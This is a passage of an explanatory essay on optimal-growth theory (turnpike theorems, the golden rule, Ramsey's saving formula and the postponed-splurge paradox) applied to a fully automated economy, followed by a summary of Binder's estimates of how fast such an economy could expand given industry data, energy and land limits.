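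HET Website's *Optimal Growth* explains the same pattern for a planner who has to leave a minimum amount of capital at the end. Leaving more than the minimum wastes capital that people could have consumed. The more time the planner has, the less she has to save each year to reach the minimum, and the closer the best path bends to the steady state she would choose if the plan had no end.

Radner's value-loss method carries over to these plans, with losses of welfare in place of losses of market value. Faulwasser and Grüne sketch such a proof. Each period spent away from the best steady state loses at least a fixed amount of welfare compared with staying there. A planner who went straight to the steady state and stayed would lose welfare only on the way there. A plan that kept straying would eventually lose more, so the best plan can spend only a limited number of periods away from the steady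 state.

McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, applied the method to economies whose production possibilities and goals change over time, and his proofs do not require a best balanced path to exist. In results of this type, the best plans from different starting points converge, so an economy's initial stocks eventually matter little, even without a fixed steady state.

Mathematicians in control theory, which studies how to steer systems over time, have found more precise results. For linear systems with quadratic costs, Trélat and Zuazua prove that the distance from the best steady state at time t is at most a constant times

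e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T − t)),

where ν (nu) is a positive number that does not depend on the length of the plan, T. The first term shrinks as the plan gets under way and the second grows as the end approaches, so departures from the steady state are concentrated at the two ends. A planner can therefore do almost as well as possible by going to the steady state, staying there and leaving shortly before the end.

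Faulwasser and Grüne use a fishery to show why plans leave the steady state. If fish are scarce, the best policy is to wait until their density reaches 2.75 units, a little over half of the highest density the water can sustain, before fishing. The fleet then catches just enough to keep the density there. Near the end it fishes at the maximum rate, because fish left after the plan ends have no value in it. In other versions of the problem, the planner leaves the steady state because the remaining fish have a value of their own or because the plan requires a different final stock. With no final date, there is no last phase. The farmer would approach 100 sacks a year and keep eating that much forever.

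### Where the theorems weaken or fail

Radner named two conditions as the most restrictive. The first is that the goal must scale with the final stocks, which rules out a planner who wants nothing beyond a certain amount. Suppose the planner in the workerless economy wants 1,000 rations at the final date and places no value on any more. Starting from one machine, she can reach this target in 19 periods, 18 of them spent building machines. If she has 100 periods, she can spend the other 81 making rations for people to eat and still meet the target, so she doesn't need to keep the economy growing at its maximal rate.

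The second condition is that there is only one fastest direction of growth. If there are several, a plan can move between them without losing value. *Gale Economy with Investments and Limit Technology* (Panek, 2022) calls such a family of paths a "multilane turnpike" and proves that the best long plans almost always stay close to it. This holds even though the planner in Panek's model has to invest part of output to improve production methods, which approach a limit over time. The usual assumption is that technology improves without such investment. Panek proves only a weak version of the turnpike result and leaves stronger ones as a conjecture.

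The turnpike can also shift when technology changes for other reasons. In *A Twisted Turnpike*, Keeler (1970) studied how much of the theory still holds when production possibilities vary over time. He found that, under certain conditions, the range of prices compatible with efficient plans narrows toward zero. But the old ray can't serve as the turnpike for a plan that extends past the point where land or ore runs out.

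The planner must also be able to reach the turnpike and gain enough from it to justify the move. Without discounting, the gains from a better steady state outweigh any finite loss from reaching it if the plan is long enough, but with discounting they may not. *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control* (Grüne and Krügel, 2021) gives an example with two steady states, in which the system must pass through a stretch of losses to get from the worse one to the better one. If the system starts near the worse one and each period counts 80 percent as much as the one before, the best plan moves to the better one within three periods. If each period counts 67 percent as much or less, the best plan stays near the worse one. At 70 percent, where the system ends up depends on where it starts.

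In another of their examples, the best plan settles at a resting point when each period counts 70 percent as much as the one before, but runs to the edge of the permitted range at about 60 percent. These systems are abstract, and the percentages can't be applied to real economies. But the examples show that an impatient planner may leave an economy in poor proportions because the benefits of changing them come too late to count for much. In models with several kinds of capital, economists have constructed cases of heavy discounting in which the best plan cycles forever or behaves chaotically.

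Random shocks complicate the theory further. Economists have proved turnpike theorems for many particular models with such shocks, but general results in control theory came much later. *Uniform-in-time convergence and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2026) credits mathematicians Sun, Wang and Yong with the first rigorous results for linear systems with quadratic costs. There are still few results for large groups of decision-makers who all face the same shocks, a situation closer to that of firms in a real economy.

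The consumption theorems need a steady state to approach, which is their most important limit for an automated economy. The farmer has a steady state because each extra sack of seed yields less than the one before. In the workerless machine economy, the thousandth machine yields as much as the first, so there is no number of machines at which building another stops being worthwhile. Valuing consumption at every date doesn't guarantee that people in this economy eat early. A planner who counts every ration equally, whenever people eat it, faces the same arithmetic as the planner who could store rations. Over ten periods she gets the same total of 51, and nobody eats before period eight. To decide whether people should eat sooner, she needs a discount rate and a value for η.

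## How much a planner who cares only about consumers would reinvest

The farmer with limited land can eat at most 100 sacks a year for ever. She does this by sowing 100 sacks from every harvest of 200, a saving rate of 50 percent. Economists call the saving rate that gives the highest consumption a society can sustain the golden rule. Edmund Phelps named it in 1961 after the maxim about treating others as you would have them treat you, because every generation saves the same share of its income.

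The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the rule in two equivalent forms in its background paper for Phelps's 2006 Nobel Prize. The saving rate should equal capital's share of national income, and the return on capital should equal the growth rate of output. Both hold on the farm. A 1 percent increase in seed raises the harvest by half a percent, so in a competitive market the owners of the seed would earn half the harvest, which is the share she replants. The last sack she sows yields one sack, so its return is zero, the same as the growth rate of her harvest.

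Suppose she sows 144 sacks a year instead. The harvest is 240 and she eats 96. If she cuts back to sowing 100, she eats 140 sacks in the year she makes the change and 100 in every later year. She eats more every year, so the extra seed was wasted. Phelps proved the general result, now called the Phelps–Koopmans theorem, in 1965 with help from Tjalling Koopmans. Ray explains in *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* that if capital stays clearly and permanently above the golden rule level, another plan with the same starting stock provides at least as much consumption at every date and more at some date. This is true however a planner weighs one generation against another. Peter Diamond showed, also in 1965, that competitive markets can produce such waste, and economists have since devised tests for it.

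Saving too little, unlike saving too much, can only be corrected by eating less at first. If the farmer sows 64 sacks a year, the harvest is 160 and she again eats 96. To reach the golden rule, she has to sow 100 sacks from a harvest of 160 and eat only 60 that year, 36 fewer than usual. After that she eats four more sacks a year than she used to, so she needs nine years to make up the loss. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how much she cares about later years. If each year counts 90 percent as much as the one before, she should sow 81 sacks and eat 99, a saving rate of 45 percent. Economists call this the modified golden rule.

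A planner who discounts the future therefore reinvests less than the golden-rule level, and Ray points out that the theorem matters mainly to people who refuse to discount. Ray constructed exceptions, but they require stretches of increasing returns and people who prefer alternating high and low consumption to steady consumption.

### No ceiling without workers

Phelps proved that a golden rule exists under certain conditions, which the encyclopedia entry *Golden Rule in Growth Models* lists. For example, the labour force must grow at a constant rate, and production must require some labour. Full automation removes the second condition. Returns to machines never fall in the workerless economy, so there is no level of capital beyond which adding more is wasteful.

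When capital earns all the income, Phelps's rule gives an absurd saving rate of 100 percent. The other form of the rule, that growth should equal the return on capital, gives the same answer. If the return is r and people save a share s of output, growth is sr, which equals r only if s is 1. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Golden Rule Level of Capital* raises the obvious objection to saving everything: if nobody ever consumes the income, "what good is it?"

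The Phelps–Koopmans theorem gives people almost no protection either. Suppose a planner with 1,000 machines always uses 1 percent of them to make rations. People get 10 rations in the first period and about 560 ten periods later. Making one more ration in the first period means building half a machine less. That half machine would have multiplied, so the planner would have to make 58 fewer rations ten periods later to end up with as many machines as under the original plan. Nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, so the plan wastes nothing by the theorem's standard. Even reinvesting 99.9 percent for ever isn't wasteful by that standard, although reinvesting everything for ever is. To choose between plans that aren't wasteful, the planner has to compare one generation's wellbeing with another's.

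### Ramsey's formula

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how to make this comparison in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), where he asked how much of its income a nation should save. At first he gave every generation equal weight, because he considered discounting later enjoyment "ethically indefensible". He assumed that wellbeing has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and that a nation saves to approach it.

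Ramsey's friend John Maynard Keynes suggested a short argument for the resulting rule. Suppose a family with an income of £500 a year saves £300. If it spends one pound more this year, it reaches each later stage of its progress 1/300 of a year later. Ramsey put wellbeing at 3 units a year for a family that spends £200 and at 8 units a year for Bliss, so the delay loses the family 5/300, or 1/60, of a unit. Spending the extra pound also gains the family about 1/60 of a unit. The gain equals the loss, so £300 is the right amount to save. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

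Later in the paper he allowed for a discount rate and a constant return on capital, the case that fits an automated economy. Suppose a planner takes one unit of consumption from people this year and invests it. Next year they can consume 1 + r units more, but she has two reasons to value each of those units less. She gives next year's wellbeing less weight, at the discount rate ρ (rho). People will also be richer by then, and if their consumption grows at the rate g, an extra unit loses value at the rate ηg. She should invest more if the return exceeds the sum of the two, and less if it falls short. In the best plan they balance:

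r = ρ + ηg, so g = (r − ρ)/η.

This equation, the Ramsey rule, gives the growth of consumption but not its starting level. The economist Partha Dasgupta supplies the missing step in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*. Capital has to grow at the same rate as consumption. If it grew more slowly, it would eventually run out, and if it grew faster, people could have consumed more at every date. Investing a share s of output makes capital grow at the rate sr, so

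s = (r − ρ)/(ηr).

Suppose automation raises the return to 59 percent a year, the discount rate is 10 percent and η is 1.5. A planner who cares only about what people consume would still reinvest about 55 percent of output. Consumption would then grow at about 33 percent a year, doubling roughly every two years.

A higher return gives people a reason to consume more today, because they are richer, and a reason to consume less, because waiting is more rewarding. Which effect is stronger depends on η. With $100 of machines, a discount rate of 10 percent and an η of 1.5, the planner has people consume about $8 in the first year if the return is 5 percent, and $26 if it is 59 percent. At 5 percent, the machines yield only $5, so she is running them down. If η is 1, people consume $10 in the first year whatever the return. If η is below 1, a higher return makes her cut consumption in the first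 year.

Trammell and Korinek describe a simple model, by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in which automation leads people who saved nothing to start saving. Machines last one period and can do the same work as people. As long as a unit of output invested in machines yields less than one unit, nobody saves and output per person stays constant. If each period counts 90 percent as much as the one before, saving becomes worthwhile once the yield passes 1/0.9, or about 1.11 units. The economy can then grow even if people become no more patient.

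### Which values of η and ρ

Economists who study climate change have argued about these two numbers for decades, because the cost of cutting emissions comes long before most of the benefit. Dasgupta applies the formula to the values that three of them chose, with a return of 5 percent. The last column applies the same values to a return of 59 percent:

| Economist | η | ρ | Saving rate, r = 5% | Saving rate, r = 59% |
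|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Cline (1992) | 1.5 | 0 | 67% | 67% |
| William Nordhaus (1994) | 1 | 3% | 40% | 95% |
| Nicholas Stern (2007) | 1 | 0.1% | 98% | 99.8% |

Dasgupta calls the 98 percent figure "outlandish", especially because the formula gives the same saving rate however poor a society is. At a 5 percent return, Nordhaus's planner saves about as much as China has in recent years. With automated machines, the return is 59 percent, so her 3 percent discount rate hardly matters and she saves nearly as much as Stern's planner. As the return rises, the saving rate approaches 1/η whatever the discount rate, so η becomes more important.

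A 5 percent return implies $20 of capital for every dollar of annual output. Dasgupta defends that ratio by counting education, knowledge and ecosystems as capital. If only buildings, machines and other produced goods count, the ratio is about 3. The gap between the two ratios gives a rough idea of why automation would raise the return so much. When machines replace skilled people, an economy no longer needs to raise and educate anyone to expand production.

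Surveys and studies of behaviour put η mostly between 1 and 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, the average η was 1.35 and the most common answer was 1. For ρ, the median was 0.5 percent a year and the most common answer was zero. In 2006 Raj Chetty estimated η at about 1 from how people change their working hours when wages change, and argued that values above 2 were hard to reconcile with the evidence. All these figures come from economies that take decades to double people's incomes. At growth of 33 percent a year, consumption would rise about 26-fold in a decade, and nobody has observed how quickly extra consumption loses value over such a range. If people approach something like Ramsey's Bliss, η rises as they get richer and the planner should save less.

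*Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) surveys the wider debate, including how the Ramsey rule relates to market interest rates. Interest rates alone can't determine both of the rule's unknowns, the discount rate and η. If the return is 5 percent and consumption grows at 2 percent, a discount rate of 3 percent with an η of 1 fits the data as well as a discount rate of 1 percent with an η of 2. Both pairs give a saving rate of 40 percent. But at a return of 59 percent, the first pair gives a saving rate of 95 percent and the second gives 49 percent. Two planners who agree about today's economy could therefore disagree about whether an automated one should consume a twentieth of its output or about half.

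Some economists would rather not choose these numbers for other people. Koopmans, in *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, describes a school, represented by Peter Bauer, that accepts whatever balance between generations results from the saving decisions of people alive now. Those decisions depend on who has income to save, and future generations have no part in them.

Among those who do choose, Dasgupta finds that economists have tended to favour a positive discount rate while philosophers have insisted on zero. He also gives an argument for discounting that is stronger under automation. Because investment is productive, a sacrifice today gives later generations more than the present one loses, and they can't give anything back. Counting everyone equally therefore requires the largest sacrifices from the earliest and poorest generations, and the higher the return, the wider the gap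 between them and their descendants. But discounting can also harm later generations. In a model by Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal in which production needs an exhaustible resource, a positive discount rate makes consumption eventually fall toward zero.

### The indefinitely postponed splurge

Ramsey's formula can give a saving rate above 100 percent. With a discount rate of 10 percent, an η of 0.8 and a return of 59 percent, the planner would have to invest 104 percent of output, which is impossible, and no best plan exists.

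Suppose she is about to hold a feast and considers waiting until the economy can provide one twice as large. With η at 0.8, twice the food gives about 15 percent more wellbeing. If the return is 5 percent, the wait is almost 14 years and discounting takes away three quarters of the feast's value, so she shouldn't wait. If the return is 59 percent, the wait is only 14 months and discounting takes away 11 percent. The postponed feast is then worth about 2 percent more, so she should wait. When the 14 months are over, the same calculation applies, so she should wait again.

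In general, the wellbeing from consuming c is proportional to c to the power 1 − η when η is below 1. A year's delay raises it at the rate (1 − η)r, while discounting lowers it at the rate ρ. In an economy with a constant return and no final date, a best plan therefore exists only if

ρ > (1 − η)r.

In this example, the right-hand side is 1 percent when the return is 5 percent and 11.8 percent when the return is 59 percent. The condition fails once the return reaches 50 percent. The planner's saving rate is extreme well before that, at 83 percent when the return is 30 percent and 97 percent when it is 45 percent. Automation can thus leave the planner with an objective that has no solution, even though the same objective worked for an ordinary economy. If η is above 1, the condition holds for any return, even with a discount rate of zero. If η is exactly 1, any positive discount rate is enough.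 But the two most common answers in Drupp's survey, an η of 1 and a discount rate of zero, do not satisfy the condition together.

Koopmans (1966), in *Objectives, Constraints and Outcomes in Optimal Growth Models*, called this kind of failure "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". As Shiell (2005) explains in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, Koopmans's own case was different because it had ordinary workers and diminishing returns, but the population grew for ever and the planner counted every person equally, without discounting. A society that builds up capital can later run it down in a splurge of consumption. The later the splurge, the more people share in it and the more total wellbeing it yields, so the planner always prefers to wait. In both cases, never splurging is the worst plan, but every plan that includes a splurge is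 worse than one with a later splurge.

The machine economy is the simplest example of this logic. A planner who wants the largest possible total of rations has an η of zero. Suppose she doesn't discount, starts with one machine and plans for ten periods. Like the planner who could store rations, she builds for seven periods and has people eat about 51 rations over the last three. Each ration she gives up builds half a machine, which takes two more periods to produce a ration, so she stops building only near the end. Each period added to the plan raises the total by half and delays the first meal by one period, so nobody eats for the first 97 periods of a 100-period plan, and nobody ever eats if the plan has no end.

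A planner with logarithmic utility, which means an η of 1, behaves quite differently. Suppose each period counts 90 percent as much as the one before and the plan has no end. If she starts with 1,000 machines and makes no rations, she has 1,500 machines at the end of the period. Her best plan is always to spend a tenth of this potential wealth on consumption, here 150 machines' worth. A ration costs half a machine, so people get 300 rations. In every period, 30 percent of the machines make rations, the rest build more machines, and the economy grows by 35 percent. With 1,000 machines at the start, the two plans provide these rations:

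| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total over ten periods | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17,086 | 17,086 | 17,086 |
| Logarithmic, no final date | 300 | 405 | 547 | 738 | 996 | 1,345 | 1,816 | 2,452 | 3,310 | 4,468 |

By the sixth period, people under the logarithmic plan get more than the 1,000 rations they would have had if every machine had made rations from the start. Over the ten periods they get about 16,400 rations, less than a third of the other plan's total, but they eat in every period and still have about 20,100 machines at the end.

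The plans differ mainly because their objectives count a period with no food differently. In the first plan, such a period adds nothing to the total, and a large enough feast can make up for it. When η is 1 or more, wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so no later feast can make up for a period of starvation. This rules out zero consumption but not very low consumption. If each period counted 99 percent as much as the one before, only 3 percent of the machines would make rations.

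### Comparing plans that never end

One response to the paradox is to look for a better way to add up wellbeing over an endless future. Ramsey used the shortfall from Bliss, which can have a finite total even when wellbeing itself does not. If η is constant, it must be above 1 for this to work, because otherwise wellbeing has no upper limit. In 1965, Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker found a more general method, the overtaking criterion, which ranks one plan above another if its running total of wellbeing is at least as high at every date after some point.

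This criterion can rank plans whose totals are infinite, but there is still no best plan, because a plan with a later splurge overtakes one with an earlier splurge. Dasgupta, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simpler example that he credits to David Gale. An endless line of generations has to share one cake, and the planner gives them all equal weight. Any unequal division could be made fairer, but the only equal division gives everyone nothing.

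Koopmans and Diamond also proved that any numerical measure of wellbeing across endless generations must discount later generations if it has two properties. The measure always rises when one generation gains and no other loses, and it never jumps when wellbeing changes only slightly. Shiell reports that economists have since proved that complete rankings without discounting exist, but the proofs give no way to write such a ranking down, so a planner couldn't use one.

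Koopmans concluded that people should test an ethical principle on possible economies before committing to it. In a discussion printed in the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a critic objected to the way he drew ethical limits from the mathematics. Koopmans had found that negative discount rates are impossible if time has no end. The critic added that if time has no beginning either, positive rates are also impossible in a stationary economy, which leaves only zero. The critic thought it a fallacy to conclude that people have no choice of discount rate. The objection is partly fair, because the modeller decides whether time is infinite. But a planner who faces a long, finite future has much the same problem in practice, as the plan of 100 periods shows.

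### Mortality and fairness

Ramsey showed that someone with a long but limited life saves at first and later spends heavily, which he called "splashing". A planner who cares only about people alive today likewise has a final date, perhaps a century away, after which consumption is worth nothing to her. A best plan then exists even if η is 0.8, the discount rate is 10 percent and the return is 59 percent. But people would still consume little in the early years, and many of the older ones would die before the splashing began. Consumption starts at 2.6 percent of output if the plan lasts 40 years, and at 0.8 percent if it lasts 80 years.

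Mortality also makes long plans hard to keep. Ramsey had to assume that no later generation would selfishly consume what earlier ones had saved. Phelps and Robert Pollak dropped this assumption in 1968. In their model, parents care equally about their children's and grandchildren's consumption but care more about their own. They want their children to save more for the grandchildren than the children, who also favor themselves, want to save. If every generation reasons this way, a plan to postpone a splurge indefinitely fails when one generation decides to splurge. The Nobel Prize paper notes that in this model a rule forcing all generations to save more can make every one of them better off.

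Some economists start from fairness instead of adding up wellbeing. A planner following the philosopher John Rawls could try to make the worst-off generation as well off as possible. In the machine economy, all 1,000 machines would make rations in every period, because any investment would leave the first generation with fewer than 1,000 rations. This avoids the postponed splurge, but it also gives up any growth, no matter how small a sacrifice the first generation would have to make to help later ones. Phelps and John Riley found in 1978 that the rule can allow some accumulation when generations overlap. In Ramsey's formula, a very high η has a similar effect. At an η of 10, with a return of 59 percent and a discount rate of 10 percent, the saving rate drops to 8 percent.

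Shiell proposes an intergenerational contract to solve Koopmans's version of the paradox. Early generations agree to build up capital, and later ones agree to consume no more than the golden rule level. Consumption may never fall, so there is no reason to save for a splurge that leaner times would have to follow. This works in Shiell's model because diminishing returns give it a golden rule. In an automated economy with a constant return, the planner could let people consume nothing for a century and then give them the whole output for ever, without running down any machines. Consumption would never fall, so the contract would allow this. If ρ is below (1 − η)r, waiting two centuries would be better still. To prevent such delays, the contract would also have to guarantee some consumption to the earliest generations.

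### The risk of catastrophe

Even planners who value all generations equally have reason to discount the future if humanity might not survive to enjoy what it saves. A yearly risk of extinction has exactly the same effect as a discount rate, because later wellbeing counts only if someone is alive to experience it. Interpreted as such a risk, Stern's 0.1 percent rate implies a chance of about 10 percent that humanity dies out within a century. A 10 percent rate would imply only a 37 percent chance of surviving the next decade.

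For the planner with an η of 0.8, a discount rate of 10 percent and a return of 59 percent, an additional extinction risk of 2 percent a year is enough for a best plan to exist, but she would still invest 99.6 percent of output. With logarithmic utility and no reason to discount except an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, she would invest 99.8 percent. So even when a best plan exists, it can leave people with almost nothing for a long time.

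Catastrophes that destroy machines but spare people, by contrast, lower the return on investment. Ramsey considered wars and earthquakes the most serious thing he had left out, because they destroy capital as well as the interest on it. If such events destroyed an average of 20 percent of the machines each year, the return would fall from 59 to 39 percent, ignoring the added uncertainty. The planner with an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of 10 percent would then save about 50 percent of the output left after replacing the losses, instead of 55 percent. With an η of 0.8, a best plan would exist again, at a saving rate of 93 percent.

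These calculations treat the danger as fixed. In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern allow people to influence when humanity dies out, and they set out assumptions under which a planner can still maximize the expected total of everyone's wellbeing, weighted equally. Such a planner has to consider how her investments affect the chance of survival as well as how much they yield. If rapid expansion makes catastrophe more likely, she has a reason to slow it down that doesn't appear in Ramsey's formula. She also has a reason to start with any machines that protect people.

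## How fast a real automated economy could expand

The 59 percent return in the previous section comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series in which Damon Binder estimates how fast the American economy could grow if machines did all the work. Binder, who has a doctorate in physics and works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, calculated the figure by applying von Neumann's model to government statistics. The four parts published so far cover the maximum growth rate, the transition from today's economy, better production methods and energy.

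### From industry statistics to a growth rate

The data are input-output tables, which record in dollars what every industry buys from every other. Binder's tables cover 398 American industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. For each dollar of an industry's yearly output, Binder works out which goods the industry uses up, how much capital it needs and how much of that capital wears out. If people consume nothing and the country doesn't trade, output has three uses:

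x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is the goods that industries use up, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gKx is the new capital that lets every industry grow at the rate g. The von Neumann rate is the highest g that the industries can sustain together.

Suppose an economy has a single industry that, for each dollar of yearly output, uses up 50 cents of its own product, replaces 5 cents of capital and owns 75 cents of capital. That leaves 45 cents for new capital, so the growth rate is 45/75, or 0.6 a year. The rate compounds continuously, so output rises by 82 percent in a year and doubles in about 14 months.

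Binder first assumes that labour is free and that plants run the same hours as today. The maximal growth rate is then 0.61 a year, which doubles the economy in 1.1 years. Binder then requires the economy to build its own workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock, so if its labour is worth $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks. For computing, Binder uses an estimate that a quadrillion operations per second can match a human brain. One server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, then replaces more than a hundred workers. Adding the cost of robots and servers lowers the maximal growth rate only slightly, to 0.56 a year.

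Plausible values for the brain figure span a factor of 10,000. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing workers took ten times as much computing, the growth rate would be 0.33 and the economy would double in 2.1 years. Binder recalibrated the robot and computing costs in May 2026, which moderately lowered all the growth rates.

The number of hours that plants run matters more. The table shows yearly growth rates as Binder adds one cost after another:

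| | Today's hours | Around the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining needs twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects robot factories to fall between the last two columns. With no consumption, they would grow at a rate of 0.59 to 0.95 per year, doubling every 9 to 14 months. The bottom row applies Ramsey's formula, and its figures match a discount rate of 10 percent and an η of 1.5.

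Construction delays slow growth because the steel in an unfinished factory produces nothing. If the economy grows at rate g and new capital takes T years to enter service, the capital entering service today was started when the economy was e^(−gT) times its current size. The growth rate then solves g = g₀e^(−gT), where g₀ is the rate without delays. With g₀ at 0.79 and a delay of six months, g is about 0.59, and Binder's full model gives 0.58. The table assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

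An economy growing at its maximum rate would consist largely of heavy industry. Construction would supply 19.5 percent of output, up from 4.7 percent today. Machinery would rise from 1.1 to 17.1 percent and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, while metal products, electronics and motor vehicles would each supply a little over 6 percent. Robot factories would supply only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent, which is why their costs have so little effect. These shares are calculated at today's prices, which would change a great deal.

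### The transition from today's economy

The United States makes far too little machinery and metal to start growing at that rate. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly a planner could change the economy's proportions. The planner chooses how much of each industry's capacity to use and which industries to expand, aiming for the largest possible economy at a final date. What the planner wants the economy to produce at the end hardly affects the result, because of the turnpike theorem. People keep consuming today's quantities of every good throughout. The model has only 71 industries to keep the calculation manageable.

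Industries grow at very different speeds. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so low. Energy is the slowest of the important industries, since it is already large and needs a lot of capital. Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything else requires it. Without construction delays, energy output takes this many years to grow:

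| Energy output | Today's hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times today's | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times today's | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The first doubling takes longest because the economy has to build up its capital-goods industries first. After two or three doublings it is close to the von Neumann ray. Realistic delays extend the 2.4 years to about four.

The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, a huge increase but not an obviously impossible one. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. At that pace, production would reach about 16 million a year in 2030.

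The expansion doesn't need a national plan or a large initial investment. In a simpler model, Binder has investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate group of automated industries that reinvest everything they make. If investors put in 13 percent, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 percent, it takes about twelve. The automated industries double in size about once a year, so starting 130 times smaller delays them by only about seven years.

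Tearing down existing buildings for their materials would hardly help. American fixed assets are worth roughly $50 trillion, but much of that is housing and other property that people use, and most of it is little use for building factories. Even with unrealistically good recycling, demolition would bring forward the growth in energy output by a few months at most.

### What it costs to keep people supplied

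If consumption stays at today's level while output grows, the saving rate rises. In Part 2 it passes 60 percent by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. People consume as much as before, but the share of the economy's output they use falls from most of it to about a tenth.

Binder also limits the saving rate and gives people whatever the economy doesn't invest. With plants running around the clock, energy output then takes this many years to double:

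| Highest saving rate | No delays | Half-year delays | One-year delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Saving more than about 70 percent of output doesn't speed up the expansion. The industries that make capital goods are already expanding as fast as they can, and consumer products such as haircuts and breakfast cereal can't be used as capital. So during the transition, people could consume roughly 30 percent of a growing output without slowing the expansion. They couldn't all have more of everything immediately, because several industries already devote their entire surplus to households and would need time to add capacity. Within a few years, though, saving rates of 60 to 80 percent give people more to consume than low saving rates do.

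Maintaining today's consumption may still slow growth, but the model can't measure by how much because it never lets consumption fall below its present level. The model assumes this floor, and markets might not provide it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers at first, which would raise the prices of physical goods. Households whose incomes didn't rise could then afford less, even though the economy could maintain their consumption.

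Once the economy is on the von Neumann ray, how much human consumption slows growth depends on whether people get a fixed amount or a fixed share of output. A fixed amount slows growth less each year, because it becomes a smaller part of output, while a fixed share lowers the growth rate permanently. If people always received a fifth of output, a growth rate of 0.59 would fall to about 0.47, and the doubling time would rise from 14 to 18 months. After ten years the economy would be 112 times its initial size instead of 365 times, though people would be consuming 22 times as much as the whole economy produced at the start.

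Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services that people receive. This implies a doubling every 10 months with full reinvestment, which is faster than the rate of 0.59 per year that allows for mining costs and delays. At the 0.59 rate, reinvesting half would double the economy every 28 months. It would still grow more than ten times as fast as the American economy has in recent decades.

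### Ore, fuel and land

Von Neumann assumed unlimited natural resources, but rapid growth would push miners into poorer ores and deeper wells. Binder models this by raising the capital that mining needs. The growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 if all mining needs five times as much capital, and to 0.17 if it needs twenty times as much. Oil and gas cause most of the drop. Over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining would need two to three times as much capital and iron mining about 1.5 times, which together would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

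Oil would run short first, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. If electricity replaced fossil fuels, Binder estimates a growth rate of 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, using projected costs for 2030.

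Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses payback times to examine energy more closely. An industry's payback time is how long its capital takes to produce enough of the industry's own product to replace that capital, counting everything its suppliers use. If an essential industry has a payback time of two years, no economy that depends on it can grow faster than 0.5 a year. Electricity from today's solar farms has a payback time of about 1.6 years, far longer than steel or machine tools. An economy that runs on this electricity could grow at 0.48 a year, compared with 1.15 for one that burns fossil fuels. Both figures leave out offices and other capital that only human workers need, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates in Part 1.

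Binder thinks engineers could shorten the energy payback time of solar panels by building them to last one year instead of 25. The proposed panel is a thin plastic film, unrolled over the ground and held down with steel staples. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would repay the energy used to make it in about ten days. Allowing for factories and delays, the energy supply could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on solar cells and batteries that nobody yet makes at the scale required. The rest of the economy also might not keep up. Even if energy were free, the growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would limit it.

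The supply of land sets a limit that better engineering can't remove. Binder lists the materials needed for solar systems ranging from 18 terawatts to 6,000 terawatts, the largest of which would require all the land on Earth. That range spans between eight and nine doublings, so an economy that began with 18 terawatts and doubled every year would run out of land within nine years. If people kept land for homes, farms and forests, the limit would come sooner. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a 2026 conference paper, explains that the time until a resource runs out is inversely proportional to the growth rate of demand, so even the oceans' deuterium or the Sun's entire output would not support growth at a constant rate for long. The machine economy's constant return is therefore a reasonable approximation for several doublings at most, unless production moves off the planet.

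### Old methods and hidden bottlenecks

The first two parts of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assume that every industry keeps its 2017 methods. Firms chose those methods when workers were expensive and interest rates were low, so they wouldn't suit an automated economy. In Part 3, Binder considers what would change.

The most certain gain comes from removing what firms buy only because they employ people, such as offices, driver's cabs, payroll systems and staff lunches. The calculation in Part 1 still included a miner's lunch as an input to ore, much as von Neumann counted workers' rations. When delays are estimated separately for each industry, removing these purchases raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

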